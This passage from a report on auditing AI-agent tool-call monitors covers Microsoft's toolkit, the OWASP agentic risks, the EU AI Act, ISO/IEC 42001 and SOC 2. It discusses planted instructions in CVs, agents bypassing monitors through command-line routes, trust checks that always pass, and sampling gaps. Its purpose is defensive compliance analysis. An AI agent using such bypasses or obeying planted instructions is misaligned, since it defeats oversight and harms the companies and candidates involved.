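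Microsoft admits that the toolkit finds personal data only by matching text patterns, has no tests for bias, and can't handle people's requests to see the data held about them. Under MEASURE 4, Microsoft also admits that it doesn't evaluate whether its measurements are effective, which is the most serious gap for a monitor. But the ranked list of gaps leaves out the database-and-Slack problem and planted instructions, the two limitations most likely to matter to a company whose agent can use tools.

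### The OWASP list and tool misuse

OWASP, the Open Worldwide Application Security Project, is a non-profit best known for its lists of common software security flaws. The risks in its Top 10 for Agentic Applications, numbered ASI01 to ASI10, range from attackers hijacking an agent's goals to "rogue" agents that stray from their purpose. The second is tool misuse, which Microsoft's *Addressing the OWASP Top 10 Risks in Agentic AI* describes as the misuse of legitimate tools through unsafe chains of calls, ambiguous instructions or manipulated tool outputs.

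Microsoft's *OWASP Agentic Security Initiative (ASI 2026)*, another self-assessment, gives the toolkit full marks for 8 risks and partial marks for 3. These include ASI11, a risk Microsoft added for untraceable agents. On OWASP's own list of ten risks, the toolkit gets full marks for 7 and partial marks for 3.

Tool misuse is among the seven, on the evidence that the toolkit can restrict which tools an agent uses and how often. These restrictions are useful, since an agent can't misuse a tool it doesn't have, but they don't address any of the three causes in Microsoft's description. The example of the customer list on Slack involves a chain of calls that are each allowed but unsafe together. A list of permitted tools can't resolve the ambiguity in a request to "clean up old branches." Manipulated tool output usually does harm through planted instructions that reach the agent's reasoning,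 and Microsoft says the toolkit doesn't detect these. Under the definitions in the NIST assessment, this would be a partial grade.

Microsoft's launch announcement and its OWASP assessment also rely on different features for the same risks.

| Risk | Feature in the launch announcement | Evidence in the OWASP assessment | Grade |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goal hijack | Classifier that judges intent | Text patterns applied to incoming messages | Full |
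| Unexpected code execution | Privilege levels with resource limits | Code review tool that flags unsafe functions | Full |
| Memory poisoning | Majority voting among several models | Log that reveals tampering; no isolation of memory | Partial |
| Exploitation of people's trust in agents | Approval by several people | Audit log; no approval workflow | Partial |

In the last row, the OWASP assessment states that the toolkit has no built-in approval workflow, while the NIST assessment cites one as evidence for MANAGE 1 and names the source file. In the engine's specification, turning on the setting that requires human approval makes the default check deny every tool call. The discrepancy may arise because different packages behave differently or because Microsoft wrote the documents at different times. A company that plans to rely on human approval should test the version it has installed.

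### Why the grades do not measure threat coverage

All these grades describe the toolkit's code, so they are the same for every company that installs it. A company whose only rule is the refund cap can cite the 63%, although its threat coverage on the earlier list of ten refund threats is 10%. A company that forgot to load a policy file can cite the same figure with a threat coverage of zero.

Even in the toolkit itself, the existence of code is weak evidence that a control works. Microsoft traced two incidents to placeholder functions that were supposed to verify whether another agent could be trusted but always returned "true". An assessor who checked only that a verification function existed would have missed the problem, while testing it with an untrustworthy agent would have exposed it at once.

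A company can establish its threat coverage only by testing against its own list of threats. These tests also tend to reveal threats that no rule can catch, because the engine never receives the fact the rule would need. For example, the engine can detect a refund to a stranger's account only if somebody supplies the account on file as well as the one in the call.

### Research on translating norms into rules

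Microsoft started with its software and looked for requirements that matched it, whereas Koch (2026), in *From Governance Norms to Enforceable Controls*, starts with the requirements and identifies which ones software can enforce when an agent calls a tool. Koch points out that an organisation can satisfy a governance framework while its agent has no meaningful runtime controls.

His method rewrites each requirement as seven items: who acts, what they do, what it affects, the precondition, the decision, the evidence, and the person accountable. For example, "No refunds before return" becomes a rule that the agent may issue a refund from the company's account only if the return status is "received", and that the refund is otherwise denied. The decision is logged, and the head of customer service is accountable. Koch then considers whether the software can observe the precondition before the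 action, whether the rule is clear-cut, how much judgement it needs, and whether a mistake would be hard to undo. Requirements that do badly on these points are handled through system design, later audit or human review.

Koch gives the example of a purchasing agent with five requirements. Sending orders only to approved vendors and getting human approval above EUR 5,000 are both highly enforceable at runtime. Limiting the agent to the systems it needs is nearly as enforceable, and works best if the company never gives it credentials for other systems. Making every action traceable depends partly on logging at the time and partly on reviewing afterwards. Keeping supplier rankings fair, explainable and contestable scores low on runtime enforceability, so he leaves it to periodic audits and human review.

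This division seems right, though software can apply only part of the approval rule. It can determine that a EUR 6,000 purchase needs a person's approval, but that person still has to judge whether the purchase is sensible.

In *Policy Cards*, Mavračić (2025) is more optimistic about what rules can express. A Policy Card is a structured file that lists what an agent may do, what it must not do and what it must refer to a person, along with the evidence to keep. Mavračić suggests that cards can also encode ethical commitments, such as fairness thresholds. A single payment has no approval rate, but a company could compute the rates for different groups over a month and set a limit. The limit would then work as a periodic audit, which is where Koch would put it.

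The example card for a bank's payment agent shows how precise such rules can be. The agent may send up to 2,000 to a known payee if the customer has passed identity checks and the risk score is below 0.7. It must refer the payment to a person if the score is higher, or if the payee is new and the amount is at least 1,000. It must refuse if the customer has failed the identity checks or there is a sanctions match. The rule is deterministic, but it depends on a risk score that presumably comes from another model, and it can be no more reliable than that score.

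The three rules Mavračić prints also leave some cases undecided. None of them matches a low-risk payment of 500 to a new payee or one of 3,000 to a known payee. The full card may have rules for these cases. If it doesn't, the outcome depends on the default, as in Microsoft's engine.

*AAGATE* (Huang, Lambros and colleagues, 2025) addresses traffic coverage, which the other two mostly don't. It describes a platform whose network blocks all outgoing traffic except through one gateway, so an agent can't reach the payment service from a command line. AWS also checks tool calls at a gateway, using Cedar rules, and its tutorial uses a refund tool as the example. Microsoft's engine runs inside the application, and Microsoft recommends separate network controls to catch agents that bypass it.

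Huang and colleagues also use a language model to translate regulations into Rego rules. This is quick, but it is risky for the requirements that Koch would send to a person, because the model may turn an open-ended duty into a narrower condition. They list flawed policy logic among the platform's own risks but report no measurement of how faithful the translations are. Researchers could measure this by having lawyers decide a few hundred cases under the original text and comparing their decisions with those of the translated rules.

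None of these papers tests its mapping. Koch states that his method is a design framework without empirical validation, and he worked from public summaries of the ISO standards instead of their clauses. The validator for Policy Cards requires at least one reference each to NIST, ISO/IEC 42001 and the EU AI Act, but it can't check whether the references are apt. The table linking AAGATE's features to the same three documents mostly cites sections of the paper itself as evidence. The paper's appendix has screenshots of a prototype but no detection results.

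A basic test of the grades would take little work. Two assessors who hadn't seen Microsoft's grades could apply its three definitions to the same evidence, this time for all 72 subcategories, and compare their answers. If they often disagreed, the percentages would mean little even as a measure of framework coverage.

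## The EU AI Act

The EU AI Act is a law, whereas NIST's framework is voluntary. Anyone who sells or uses a high-risk AI system in the European Union will have to document how they test, log and supervise it. A tool-call monitor can supply part of that documentation.

Most of these duties were due to begin in August 2026, but the EU's legislators postponed them with an amendment, the Digital Omnibus on AI. The amendment took effect on 27 July, six days before the original deadline, according to ERTICO's *Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force*. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 19*, the duties now start on 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in the Act's Annex III and on 2 August 2028 for AI in products covered by EU safety laws (Annex I).

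### An agent that screens job applicants

The Act classifies a system mainly by its intended purpose, whether or not it is an agent. Under Annex I, an agent is high-risk if it is, or is a safety component of, a product that needs an outside safety assessment, such as certain medical devices. Under Annex III, it is high-risk if its purpose is listed there, such as credit scoring or school admissions. Secure Privacy's *EU AI Act Article 26 deployer obligations* notes that CV screening is also listed. The refund agent fits neither annex, so the high-risk duties wouldn't apply to it or its monitor.

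Suppose instead that a software company sells an agent that screens job applicants, and a retailer uses it for 12,000 applications a year. The agent reads each application, checks the employment history, scores the candidate, and books an interview or emails a rejection. A built-in monitor checks every tool call. It holds each rejection until a recruiter approves it, blocks searches of candidates' social media, and runs a classifier that looks for instructions hidden in CVs.

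The law firm Osborne Clarke reproduces the Act's definitions in *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026). Under them, the software company is the provider and the retailer is the deployer. If the retailer had built the agent for its own use, it would be both. The retailer could also become the provider by setting a general office assistant to screen CVs, because Article 25 makes a company the provider if it changes a system's purpose in a way that makes the system high-risk.

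Article 6 exempts some Annex III systems that pose no significant risk, such as an agent that only converts CVs to a standard layout. The exemption never applies to a system that profiles people, and scoring candidates almost certainly counts as profiling.

### What each duty leaves in writing

The high-risk articles don't mention tool-call monitors. They regulate the whole system, so a monitor's error rates matter only as part of the evidence about how the agent performs.

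| Duty | Who | Resulting document | Limitations required? | Error rates required? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Risk management (Art. 9) | Provider | Risk file and test results | Residual risks, judged acceptable | Results against thresholds the provider sets |
| Logs (Arts. 12 and 19) | Provider | Event logs, kept for at least six months | No | No |
| Information for deployers (Art. 13) | Provider | Instructions for use | Yes | Expected accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity |
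| Human oversight (Art. 14) | Provider, with measures for the deployer | Description of the measures in the instructions | Overseers must be able to understand them | No |
| Accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity (Art. 15) | Provider | Accuracy figures in the instructions | Through Art. 13 | Accuracy, by metrics the provider chooses |
| Deployer's monitoring (Art. 26) | Deployer | Logs, incident notices, notices to candidates | No | No |
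| Post-market monitoring (Art. 72) | Provider | Monitoring plan and performance data | Not expressly | No specific rate |
| Technical file (Annex IV) | Provider | File for the authorities | Yes | Accuracy and test reports |

The provider of a recruitment system assesses its own conformity with these requirements. No outside body has to review the file before the first sale, so the Act doesn't give customers anything like an auditor's opinion. A national authority can demand the file later.

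### Thresholds and accuracy metrics

Under Article 9 of the Act, the provider must identify foreseeable risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, and reduce them until it judges the remaining risk acceptable, both for each hazard and overall. The article doesn't cover purely commercial losses. It doesn't require a control to stop the agent from overspending the retailer's advertising budget, but it does require one if the agent could send candidates' medical details to the wrong address.

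The provider also has to test the system against "prior defined metrics and probabilistic thresholds". This is the most useful phrase in the Act for anyone assessing a monitor, because it stops a provider from choosing the pass mark after seeing the result. The software company might decide in advance that the monitor may miss at most 5% of rejections that lack a sign-off. The Act doesn't set the number, and a rate that looks acceptable for one customer may not look acceptable across all of them. If the agent attempts 60 such rejections a year at the retailer, a 5% miss rate lets through 3 there, but 1,200 across 400 similar customers.

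Article 15 requires the provider to declare the system's accuracy and the metrics used to measure it. Accuracy is a poor metric for a monitor. If one tool call in a thousand is harmful, a monitor that allows everything is 99.9% accurate but misses every harmful call. A compliance checklist from the German research institute Fraunhofer FOKUS, also called *Article 15*, includes a yes-or-no item on whether the system's "accuracy, error rates and limits" are documented, and a provider could answer yes by reporting the 99.9% figure.

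*VeriWeave Govern* (Mohsenzadegan, Tavakkoli and Kyamakya, 2026) reports the harmful errors separately. Its rule-based monitor denies a call if any matching rule forbids it. Otherwise, it sends the call to a person if a rule requires review, required evidence is missing or no rule matches, and allows the call if none of these conditions applies. A rejection with no record of a sign-off would therefore go to a recruiter, whereas a missing field in Microsoft's engine can let the call through. On 60,000 synthetic cases, the monitor was 98.88% accurate, and none of its roughly 670 errors wrongly allowed an action.

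That result shows the program applied its rules cautiously to cases with known answers. Judging cases under real regulations was harder. Two people independently labelled 150 cases based on EU and Austrian rules and agreed on every one, and a language model matched their answers more closely than the rule-based engines did. Mohsenzadegan and colleagues say their system doesn't decide whether an organisation complies with the law.

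For security, Article 15 requires resilience against outsiders who try to alter what the system does. The attacks it lists include "inputs designed to cause the AI model to make a mistake". Hiding "rank this applicant first" in white text on a CV fits that description, although the article doesn't name prompt injection. An overeager agent's mistakes involve no attacker, so they fall under the robustness requirement that the system be "as resilient as possible" to errors. Neither requirement sets a numerical threshold. Nolte, Rateike and Finck (2025), in *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act*, identify legal shortcomings in these provisions and in the separate ones for providers of general-purpose models.

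The amendment is more specific about guardrails in its ban on AI systems that produce intimate images of people without their consent. The ban includes systems that foreseeably do so because they lack adequate safeguards. A recital to the European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) lists "runtime prompt guardrails" among the possible safeguards. Safeguards are adequate under the recital if they match the state of the art and "demonstrably prevent or sufficiently reduce" the harm. A recital isn't binding by itself, but this one calls for evidence that the guardrail works, which no high-risk article does for a monitor of tool calls.

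### Instructions for use and the technical file

The retailer should learn what the monitor misses from the instructions for use required by Article 13. These must include the levels of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity that the provider has tested and that the retailer can expect. They must also cover any known or foreseeable circumstances that could affect those levels or put people's rights at risk. NIST's Playbook suggests comparable statements but does not require them.

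An entry for the screening agent, with invented figures, might read: "We tested 60 CVs with hidden instructions. The monitor missed 19, and the agent obeyed 12 of those. The monitor does not read text inside images." The software company might prefer to publish only the 20% failure rate (12 of 60), because it covers the whole system. The monitor's 32% miss rate (19 of 60) is also useful, because comparing the two rates shows how much the agent's own resistance contributes. If the company later switches to a model that is easier to manipulate, the system's failure rate could rise to 32% without any change to the monitor.

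A provider could argue that the Act requires only the figure for the whole system, and on a strict reading it may be right. It would find it harder to justify not mentioning text inside images, a known circumstance that affects security.

The technical file covers more than the instructions. Annex IV lists its contents, starting with the system's purpose, its versions and how it interacts with outside software, which for an agent means its tools. Later items include test reports, the system's limitations and the post-market monitoring plan. The number of planted cases and how testers chose them belong in this file. Article 11 lets smaller companies use a simplified form, which outside assessors must accept, so how much those companies say about a monitor may depend on the form's design.

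Candidates don't receive either document, but the retailer has to tell them that it is using a high-risk system to make or support decisions about them. Under Article 86, a candidate significantly affected by such a decision can also ask the retailer for a clear explanation of the system's role and the main elements of the decision. Neither duty explicitly covers error rates.

### What the logs must contain

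Article 12 requires high-risk systems to be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. The logs must help people identify risky situations or substantial changes to the system, support the provider's post-market monitoring, and let the deployer monitor the system in use. For remote biometric identification, the article lists minimum fields, such as the time of each use and the people who verified the result, but it lists none for other high-risk uses, such as recruitment.

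appliedAI Institute's *Record-Keeping*, a guide for engineers, suggests an inference log for tracing the inputs that caused unwanted behaviour. For an agent, that isn't enough. To investigate whether the screening agent turned away older candidates, the retailer would need the score, the monitor's decision, the recruiter's sign-off and confirmation that the email went out. A log with only session times and errors would probably fail Article 12, but nobody has settled how much detail is enough.

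The provider and the deployer must each keep the logs under their control for at least six months, or longer if the system's purpose requires it. Recruitment systems probably need a longer period, since a rejected candidate might complain after eight months. The limit to logs "under their control" is a bigger problem for agents. The model's supplier may hold the prompts, the software company may hold the monitor's decisions, and an email service may hold the delivery records, so each can keep its own logs properly while nobody has the whole sequence.

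### Oversight by people

Article 14 requires providers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively. These people must be able to understand the system's limitations, notice anomalies, override or reverse its output, and stop it safely. A monitor that holds tool calls can help with most of this, but stopping safely also requires planning for actions already under way. If a recruiter halts the agent partway through a batch of 300 rejections, the email service may still send those in its queue unless the stop procedure clears the queue.

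Article 14 calls for human oversight in proportion to the risk, the system's autonomy and the context, but it doesn't require a person to approve every action. However, an agent can send hundreds of rejection emails before anyone reads an alert, so it's hard to see how oversight of them could be effective without a check before they are sent.

Article 14 also covers automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a system's output. Overseers must be able to "remain aware" of it, but nobody has to measure whether awareness helps. The software company could test this by planting obviously wrong rejections in the recruiters' queue, much as Anthropic tested its paid testers with planted errors. Spain's AI supervisory agency has published a *Human oversight guideline* on Article 14.

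### Monitoring after the sale

Under Article 26, the retailer must itself follow the instructions, assign competent people to oversight and monitor the agent "on the basis of the instructions for use". What it looks for therefore depends partly on how candid the software company was in those instructions. *EU AI Act deployer evidence gaps SMEs will miss*, published by the privacy professionals' association IAPP, describes "That is the vendor's job" as a common misconception among deployers, who will have to show evidence of how they use, monitor and log each system and escalate problems.

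If the retailer has reason to think that the agent may present a risk even when used as instructed, it must inform the provider and the authorities and suspend use. A monitor's alert could be such a reason. OpenAI's staff let the ExploitGym run continue after the alert of 27 June, and a deployer that let a risky recruitment agent keep running after an alert could be breaking the law. This duty gives companies a reason to take alerts seriously, but also a reason to prefer a monitor that raises few of them.

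Article 72 requires the software company to collect and analyse data on the agent's performance throughout its life. The data can come from deployers, but the article gives the company no right to demand it. A retailer that discovers 3 unreviewed rejections may fix them without telling the company, so the company's contracts should require deployers to report misses. Where relevant, the analysis must cover interactions with other AI systems, and Recital 155 extends this to other devices and software, which seem to include an agent's tools.

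An update to the monitor counts as a substantial modification if the provider didn't plan for it in its first assessment and it affects the system's compliance. Anthropic changed auto mode's default block rules in at least eight versions. A recruitment provider that updates its monitor as often would do well to describe the expected changes in advance, which Article 13 provides for.

### Standards and log formats

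Companies were supposed to have harmonised standards to fill in the missing detail. European standards bodies write these at the Commission's request. Once the Commission has published a standard's reference, a provider that follows the standard is presumed to meet the requirements it covers. ISO/IEC 42001 is not a harmonised standard, so certification against it doesn't give a provider this presumption.

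The standards are late, and Parliament and Council cited their "delayed preparation" as one reason for the amendment, along with the slow creation of national authorities. The main draft for logging, transparency and human oversight is prEN 18229-1, and a separate project, prEN 18282, covers cybersecurity. Even a finished standard may leave the choice of miss rate to the provider, because the acceptable rate for rejections without a sign-off is of little use in setting one for medical devices.

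There is also no agreed format for agent logs. *Agent Audit Trail* (Sharif, 2026) proposes one in a draft submitted to the Internet Engineering Task Force, which publishes many of the internet's technical standards. Each record includes the agent, its version, the session, the type of action, the outcome, and whether the record was written before or after the action. The draft is one person's work in progress, which the organisation has not endorsed, and it expires in February 2027.

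For high-risk systems, Sharif requires a record before any action that changes something outside the agent, and expects another afterwards. For a rejection email, the first would record the monitor's decision and the second whether the email was sent. This fixes the fault that the assessor found in the refund log, but readers still have to distinguish "success" in the first record, which means only that the monitor allowed the action, from "success" in the second, which means that the action was completed.

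Sharif also recommends that a separate component, such as a gateway, write the records when the agent operates at a higher trust level. To reveal tampering, each record contains a fingerprint of the one before it:

*h*(*N*) = SHA-256(record *N* − 1)

SHA-256 is a function that turns any text into a short code, or fingerprint, that almost certainly changes if the text does. If someone edits record 40, its fingerprint no longer matches the one stored in record 41. But Mohsenzadegan and colleagues, who use a similar chain, point out that an attacker with full control of the store can rewrite the whole history and recompute every fingerprint. So the company has to keep a recent fingerprint somewhere the attacker can't reach, or sign the records.

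To protect privacy, the format replaces the details of each tool call with a fingerprint. An investigator can then see that the agent called the rejection tool but not whom it rejected, unless the company keeps the details elsewhere. The fingerprints may not protect candidates very well. If a call contains only a candidate number from 1 to 12,000 and one of two decisions, anyone with the log can compute all 24,000 possible fingerprints and find the match.

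The draft is unreliable as a guide to the law. It describes Article 12(2) as requiring logs to follow recognised standards, but that requirement isn't in the final text and seems to come from the Commission's 2021 proposal. It still gives August 2026 as the date for high-risk systems. It also describes ISO/IEC 24970 as a standard on system lifecycles, but the standard covers logging.

### Is the monitoring infrastructure there?

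In *We Can't Monitor AI Agents at Scale. Here's What It Will Take*, Srikumar and Nguyen (2026) argue that regulators assume companies have monitoring infrastructure that doesn't yet exist in any mature form. They cite the Act's requirement of effective human oversight as an example. They report that the share of agents' tools that take actions, such as editing files or moving money, rose from 27% to 65% between November 2024 and February 2026.

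They first argue that a bank that recorded every model call, reasoning step and tool call while checking new clients would face impractical storage and processing costs, and that the data would still be spread across companies that don't share it. These costs depend heavily on what the bank records, and Article 12 doesn't require logs of every reasoning step. If the screening agent makes 15 tool calls per application, the retailer's 12,000 applications produce 180,000 calls a year. With two records per call at Sharif's recommended maximum of 64 kilobytes, that is about 23 gigabytes a year, which fits on a cheap memory stick. The scattered data is the more serious problem because the retailer can't solve it by buying storage.

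Checking calls in real time takes computing power. Srikumar and Nguyen report that Anthropic's classifiers for model outputs at first added 23% to the cost of running a model, and now add about 1%, because a check that needs little computing covers all traffic and a more demanding one runs only on what the first flags. They give no miss rate for the two-stage design. As in auto mode, the second stage can't catch anything that the first lets through.

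Someone then has to review the alerts. Srikumar and Nguyen point to security teams that receive thousands of alerts a day, where 71% of staff report burnout, and note that judging whether an agent's decision was discriminatory takes expertise as well as time. For the retailer, false alarms would be manageable. At the 0.4% rate Anthropic measured for auto mode, 180,000 calls would produce 720 false alarms a year, or about three per working day. Signing off on rejections would take more time. If the agent proposes to reject 11,400 of the 12,000 candidates and a recruiter spends two minutes on each, the reviews take 380 hours a year. The recruiter will probably be spending only a few seconds on each rejection by the thousandth.

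Srikumar and Nguyen suggest monitoring high-stakes agents more heavily than those that, for example, summarise meetings. The Act already does this crudely by limiting these duties to high-risk systems. Srikumar and Nguyen also mention sampling, as when network engineers log one packet in a thousand. Sampling works for tracking how common something is, but it is poorly suited to catching rare harm. If the agent attempts 60 rejections without a sign-off in a year, a one-in-a-thousand sample has only about a 6% chance of including any of them.

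The delay gives companies with Annex III systems another 16 months to build what is missing. The Commission has until 2 September 2027, three months before the duties begin, to publish its guidance and template for the post-market monitoring plan. Standards and a shared log format would make it easier to combine records from several companies, and Srikumar and Nguyen want such a format to cover the model, the tools and the data accessed. A shared format would not oblige the email service to hand over its records, though, and the recruiter's 380 hours would still have to be paid for.

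Article 9 favours restricting what an agent can do before relying on a monitor, because the provider has to remove risks through design as far as technically feasible and add controls, such as a monitor, for those it can't eliminate. The software company could prevent the rejection without a sign-off by taking away the agent's email tool and having recruiters send the rejections themselves. Srikumar and Nguyen rightly reply to people who prefer restrictions to monitoring that restrictions only work against failures you can predict, but anyone could predict this one.

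## ISO/IEC 42001 and SOC 2

The EU AI Act lets the provider of a recruitment system assess its own conformity, but a customer may want an independent assessment before connecting an agent to its bank account. Companies often provide an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate for their AI management system or a SOC 2 report on their controls, but neither document has to report how often a tool-use monitor misses a harmful call.

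ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard published in December 2023, sets requirements for an AI management system, meaning the policies, responsibilities and processes an organisation uses to direct its work with AI. Dhiman (2026), in *Bridging AI Risk Frameworks*, points out that the standard governs an organisation's processes and not a specific system. Two companies could therefore hold the same certificate even if one's monitor misses 10% of harmful refunds and the other's misses 60%. Each would only need to have assessed the risk, accepted what remained and followed its own procedures.

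The company also decides which activities the certificate covers. It has to consider its circumstances and the requirements of customers and regulators, but it could still certify its product-recommendation system and leave out the refund agent, so a customer should read the scope before relying on the certificate.

### Clauses and controls that apply to a monitor

The Bureau of Indian Standards' *IS/ISO/IEC 42001* (2024) reproduces the international text unchanged. Under clause 6.1, a company sets criteria that separate acceptable from unacceptable risks, assesses its risks and chooses controls. It then compares those controls with the 38 in Annex A to check that it hasn't left out any that are necessary. It doesn't have to use all 38, and it can add its own.

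The result is a statement of applicability, which lists every necessary control and justifies what the company included or excluded. The refund company might include event logging, exclude the controls on acquiring training data because it buys its model, and add a check on every refund before payment. Under a note to the definition, the statement must reflect all identified risks. So if the company has identified the command-line route around its monitor as a risk, the statement should include that route, though it doesn't have to give the monitor's miss rate.

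Under Clause 9.1, the company decides what to monitor and measure, which methods to use, and when to do it and analyse the results, and it keeps evidence of the results. The refund company could plan to submit 40 planted refunds every month and have the head of platform engineering review the results within a week. It could also choose to measure the monitor's uptime, as it could under NIST's CA-7. An auditor could object that the clause requires methods that "ensure valid results", but it requires only "applicable" methods, and the company's AI objectives have to be measurable only "if practicable".

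Clause 8.1 also requires the company to monitor whether its controls are effective and to consider corrective action if they don't achieve the intended results. A requirement only to consider corrective action is weak for a control that protects a bank account.

Three controls in Annex A concern monitors most directly:

- **A.6.2.6, operation and monitoring:** define and document what the system's ongoing operation needs, including at least system and performance monitoring, repairs, updates and support.
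- **A.6.2.7, technical documentation:** decide what users, partners and authorities each need to know, and give it to them.
- **A.6.2.8, event logs:** decide when to keep logs, at the minimum while the system is in use.

Annex B gives guidance on each control, and a company that ignores any of it doesn't have to explain why in its statement of applicability. The guidance suggests that technical documentation cover limitations such as error rates, which would give a company an obvious place to publish a miss rate. For logs, according to Aviso Consultancy's *AI system recording of event logs*, it suggests recording the time of each use, the data the system worked on and any outputs outside the intended range. The last suggestion suits agents badly because an ordinary output can be harmful. A log limited to unusual outputs would omit a refund of 127, which is harmful only because the goods haven't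 been returned. iTeh Standards' *prEN ISO/IEC 24970*, a draft logging standard, would be more specific, as it describes categories of events that trigger an entry, including software errors and outliers.

### The refund monitor's two-stage audit

A certification audit has two stages. According to the Cloud Security Alliance's *What to Expect in the ISO 42001 Certification Process*, the auditor first reviews documents to judge whether the company is ready for the second stage. These documents include the scope, the policies, the methods for assessing risks and impacts, and the statement of applicability.

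Suppose the refund company has decided to accept up to 30 wrongful refunds a year. It expects 260 harmful attempts a year, and its monitor missed 4 of 40 planted refunds in testing, so it predicts that 26 will get through. The finance director has accepted that residual risk in writing. The auditor checks that these documents exist and agree with each other, and finds nothing wrong.

In the second stage, the auditor examines whether the company follows its written procedures and whether they work. Bright Defense's *How Can Companies Prepare For ISO 42001 Audits?* lists evidence review, sampling and interviews as the methods. In this example, the auditor traces twenty blocked refunds from the log to the decisions behind them, asks an analyst what she does when an alert arrives, and requests the results of the monthly tests, which the company has for eleven of the twelve months.

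The missing month is a nonconformity because the company didn't follow its own plan. The company has to find the cause, look for similar lapses, correct them and keep evidence of the correction. The 10% miss rate is within the limit the company chose, so it isn't a nonconformity.

The auditor may also miss a much bigger problem. A fifth of the agent's calls reach the payment service through the command line and bypass the monitor. If harmful attempts are equally common on that route, 52 of the 260 bypass the monitor, and the monitor misses about 21 of the other 208. That makes 73 wrongful refunds a year, more than twice the limit the finance director signed. The auditor can't find this from the twenty log entries. If the auditor had drawn twenty payments from the ledger instead, and a fifth of payments had bypassed the monitor, the chance of finding at least one without a log entry would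 have been 98.8%. The clauses on monitoring and auditing don't specify where the sample should come from.

According to Dhiman, a certificate typically lasts three years, with a surveillance audit each year. If the company changes the agent's model four months after an audit and the change is significant, the standard requires it to reassess the risk. The certifier may not look at that reassessment for another eight months.

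### What ISO/IEC 42006 requires of the certifier

Certifiers follow a general standard, ISO/IEC 17021-1, and since July 2025 a supplement for AI, ISO/IEC 42006. ISO (2025) intends the supplement to support certifiers' competence, consistency and reliability. NABCB, India's accreditation board for certifiers, reproduces many of the supplement's clauses in a checklist, *Artificial Intelligence Management System (AIMS) Documentation Review Report* (2026).

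Under those clauses, a certifier may not advise its clients on managing AI, information security, data protection or risk. It also may not carry out their internal audits, even under another name. It can mention an opportunity for improvement but not recommend a specific solution. The auditor could tell the refund company that a fifth of its payments have no log entry, but not which gateway to buy. The audited company still pays the certifier, and the general standard requires the certifier to show that financial pressure doesn't compromise its impartiality.

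Every auditor on the team must be able to apply knowledge of AI and of how companies monitor and measure their AI management systems. The team as a whole must have technical knowledge of the audited activity and be able to trace signs of an incident that seriously harmed people back to the responsible part of the management system. This tracing requirement is the most useful competence rule for a monitor because it requires auditors to be able to work backward from harm. For example, an auditor might start with a customer whose refund went to a stranger and work back to an untested rule. None of the competence rules requires the auditor to submit a harmful call.

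The time auditors have for such work may depend little on how busy the agent is. An annex to the final draft of the standard bases audit time on the number of people involved in the AI life cycle, with adjustments for other factors (ISO, 2025). Two twelve-person companies would then start from the same figure even if one's agent makes 10,000 calls a week and the other's makes ten million.

Certifiers also need insurance or an equivalent, but NABCB's text says this cover isn't product liability. A customer who loses money to a refund that the monitor missed shouldn't expect the certificate to serve as a guarantee. A company that wants an outside body to certify the product itself needs a separate scheme under ISO/IEC 17065, which can reuse the management certificate to avoid repeating tests. AIUC-1, a certificate for AI agents, includes technical tests.

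### How a SOC 2 auditor would test the same monitor

A SOC 2 auditor judges a company's chosen controls against criteria written by the AICPA. Almost every report covers the security criteria, and two of these matter most for a monitor. Under CC7.2, the company monitors its systems for anomalies that suggest malicious acts, natural disasters or errors threatening its objectives, and analyses whether those anomalies are security events. Under CC7.3, it evaluates whether those events have caused it to miss its objectives or could do so, and acts if so.

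CC7.2 fits overeager agents somewhat better than NIST's SI-4 because it covers errors as well as attacks. But neither mentions tool calls or sets a minimum detection rate.

Suppose the refund company writes this control: "The monitor checks every refund before payment, and an analyst reviews each alert within one working day." A Type 1 report covers the control's design on a single date, so an auditor could approve the design on 30 June even if the analyst resigned on 1 July. A Type 2 report also covers operating effectiveness over a period, often six or twelve months.

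For a Type 2 report covering January to June, the auditor might test the automated half of the control with a few refunds and check that nobody changed the rule without approval. To test the analyst's half, the auditor needs a sample, which might be 25 of the roughly 3,120 alerts generated over the period at 120 a week. If the analyst had reviewed a tenth of the alerts late, the sample would have about a 7% chance of including no late reviews.

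If the auditor finds two late reviews, the report lists them as exceptions beside the description of the test. The overall opinion can still be favourable if the auditor concludes that the company met the criterion, perhaps because a daily reconciliation would have caught the same refunds. A customer who reads only the opinion won't learn about the late reviews. The test also doesn't measure the monitor's miss rate, because it samples only refunds that the monitor flagged.

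The wording of a control affects what an auditor reports as an exception. The company claimed that the monitor checks "every" refund. An auditor who compares the ledger with the log will find command-line payments that the log is missing and report an exception. If the company had written "the monitor checks refunds", the same payments might not count as an exception.

A report can also depend on controls that it leaves to the customer. Suppose the refund company buys its monitor from a vendor with a SOC 2 report. The report's conclusions may depend on customers sending all tool calls through the monitor, loading a policy and responding to alerts, but the vendor's auditor doesn't test whether they do. If a customer forgets to load a policy file, the mistake Microsoft warns about with its toolkit, the monitor could allow every call even though the vendor has a clean report. The vendor can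 also exclude its own suppliers' controls, including those of the company whose model powers the classifier. The report may then contain little about the component that makes the decisions.

### Where a known limitation would appear

The command-line route could appear in several of these documents, though a customer usually sees only some of them.

| Document | Where the route could appear | Why a reader might not find it |
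|---|---|---|
| ISO risk assessment and treatment plan | As a risk that management accepted or plans to fix | The company never identified it, or keeps the plan internal |
| Statement of applicability | With the control meant to address it | The entry names the monitor but not the calls it misses |
| Technical documentation (A.6.2.7) | As a limitation for users | The company decides that users don't need to know |
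| ISO certificate | Nowhere | The certificate has no place for it |
| SOC 2 system description | In the account of how refunds reach the payment service | The description covers only the monitored route |
| SOC 2 tests and results | As an exception | The control claims less, or the auditor samples the log |
| SOC 2 list of customer controls | As an instruction to block other routes | The customer doesn't read or follow it |

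Errors of judgement are harder to classify under SOC 2 than missing traffic. Anthropic's classifier sometimes treats a vague request as consent, even when it is running as designed. A SOC 2 auditor would report this as a design deficiency only after concluding, from a test of harmful calls, that it kept the company from meeting a criterion. The system description must disclose certain serious incidents that resulted from failed controls, so a limitation that nobody tested for may appear in the report only after it has caused such an incident.

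ISO/IEC 42001 accommodates such a weakness better, because it requires management to accept the residual risks. But the organization has to make the necessary controls available to interested parties only "as appropriate", and a customer has no general right to see what management accepted.

### The questions auditors are told to ask

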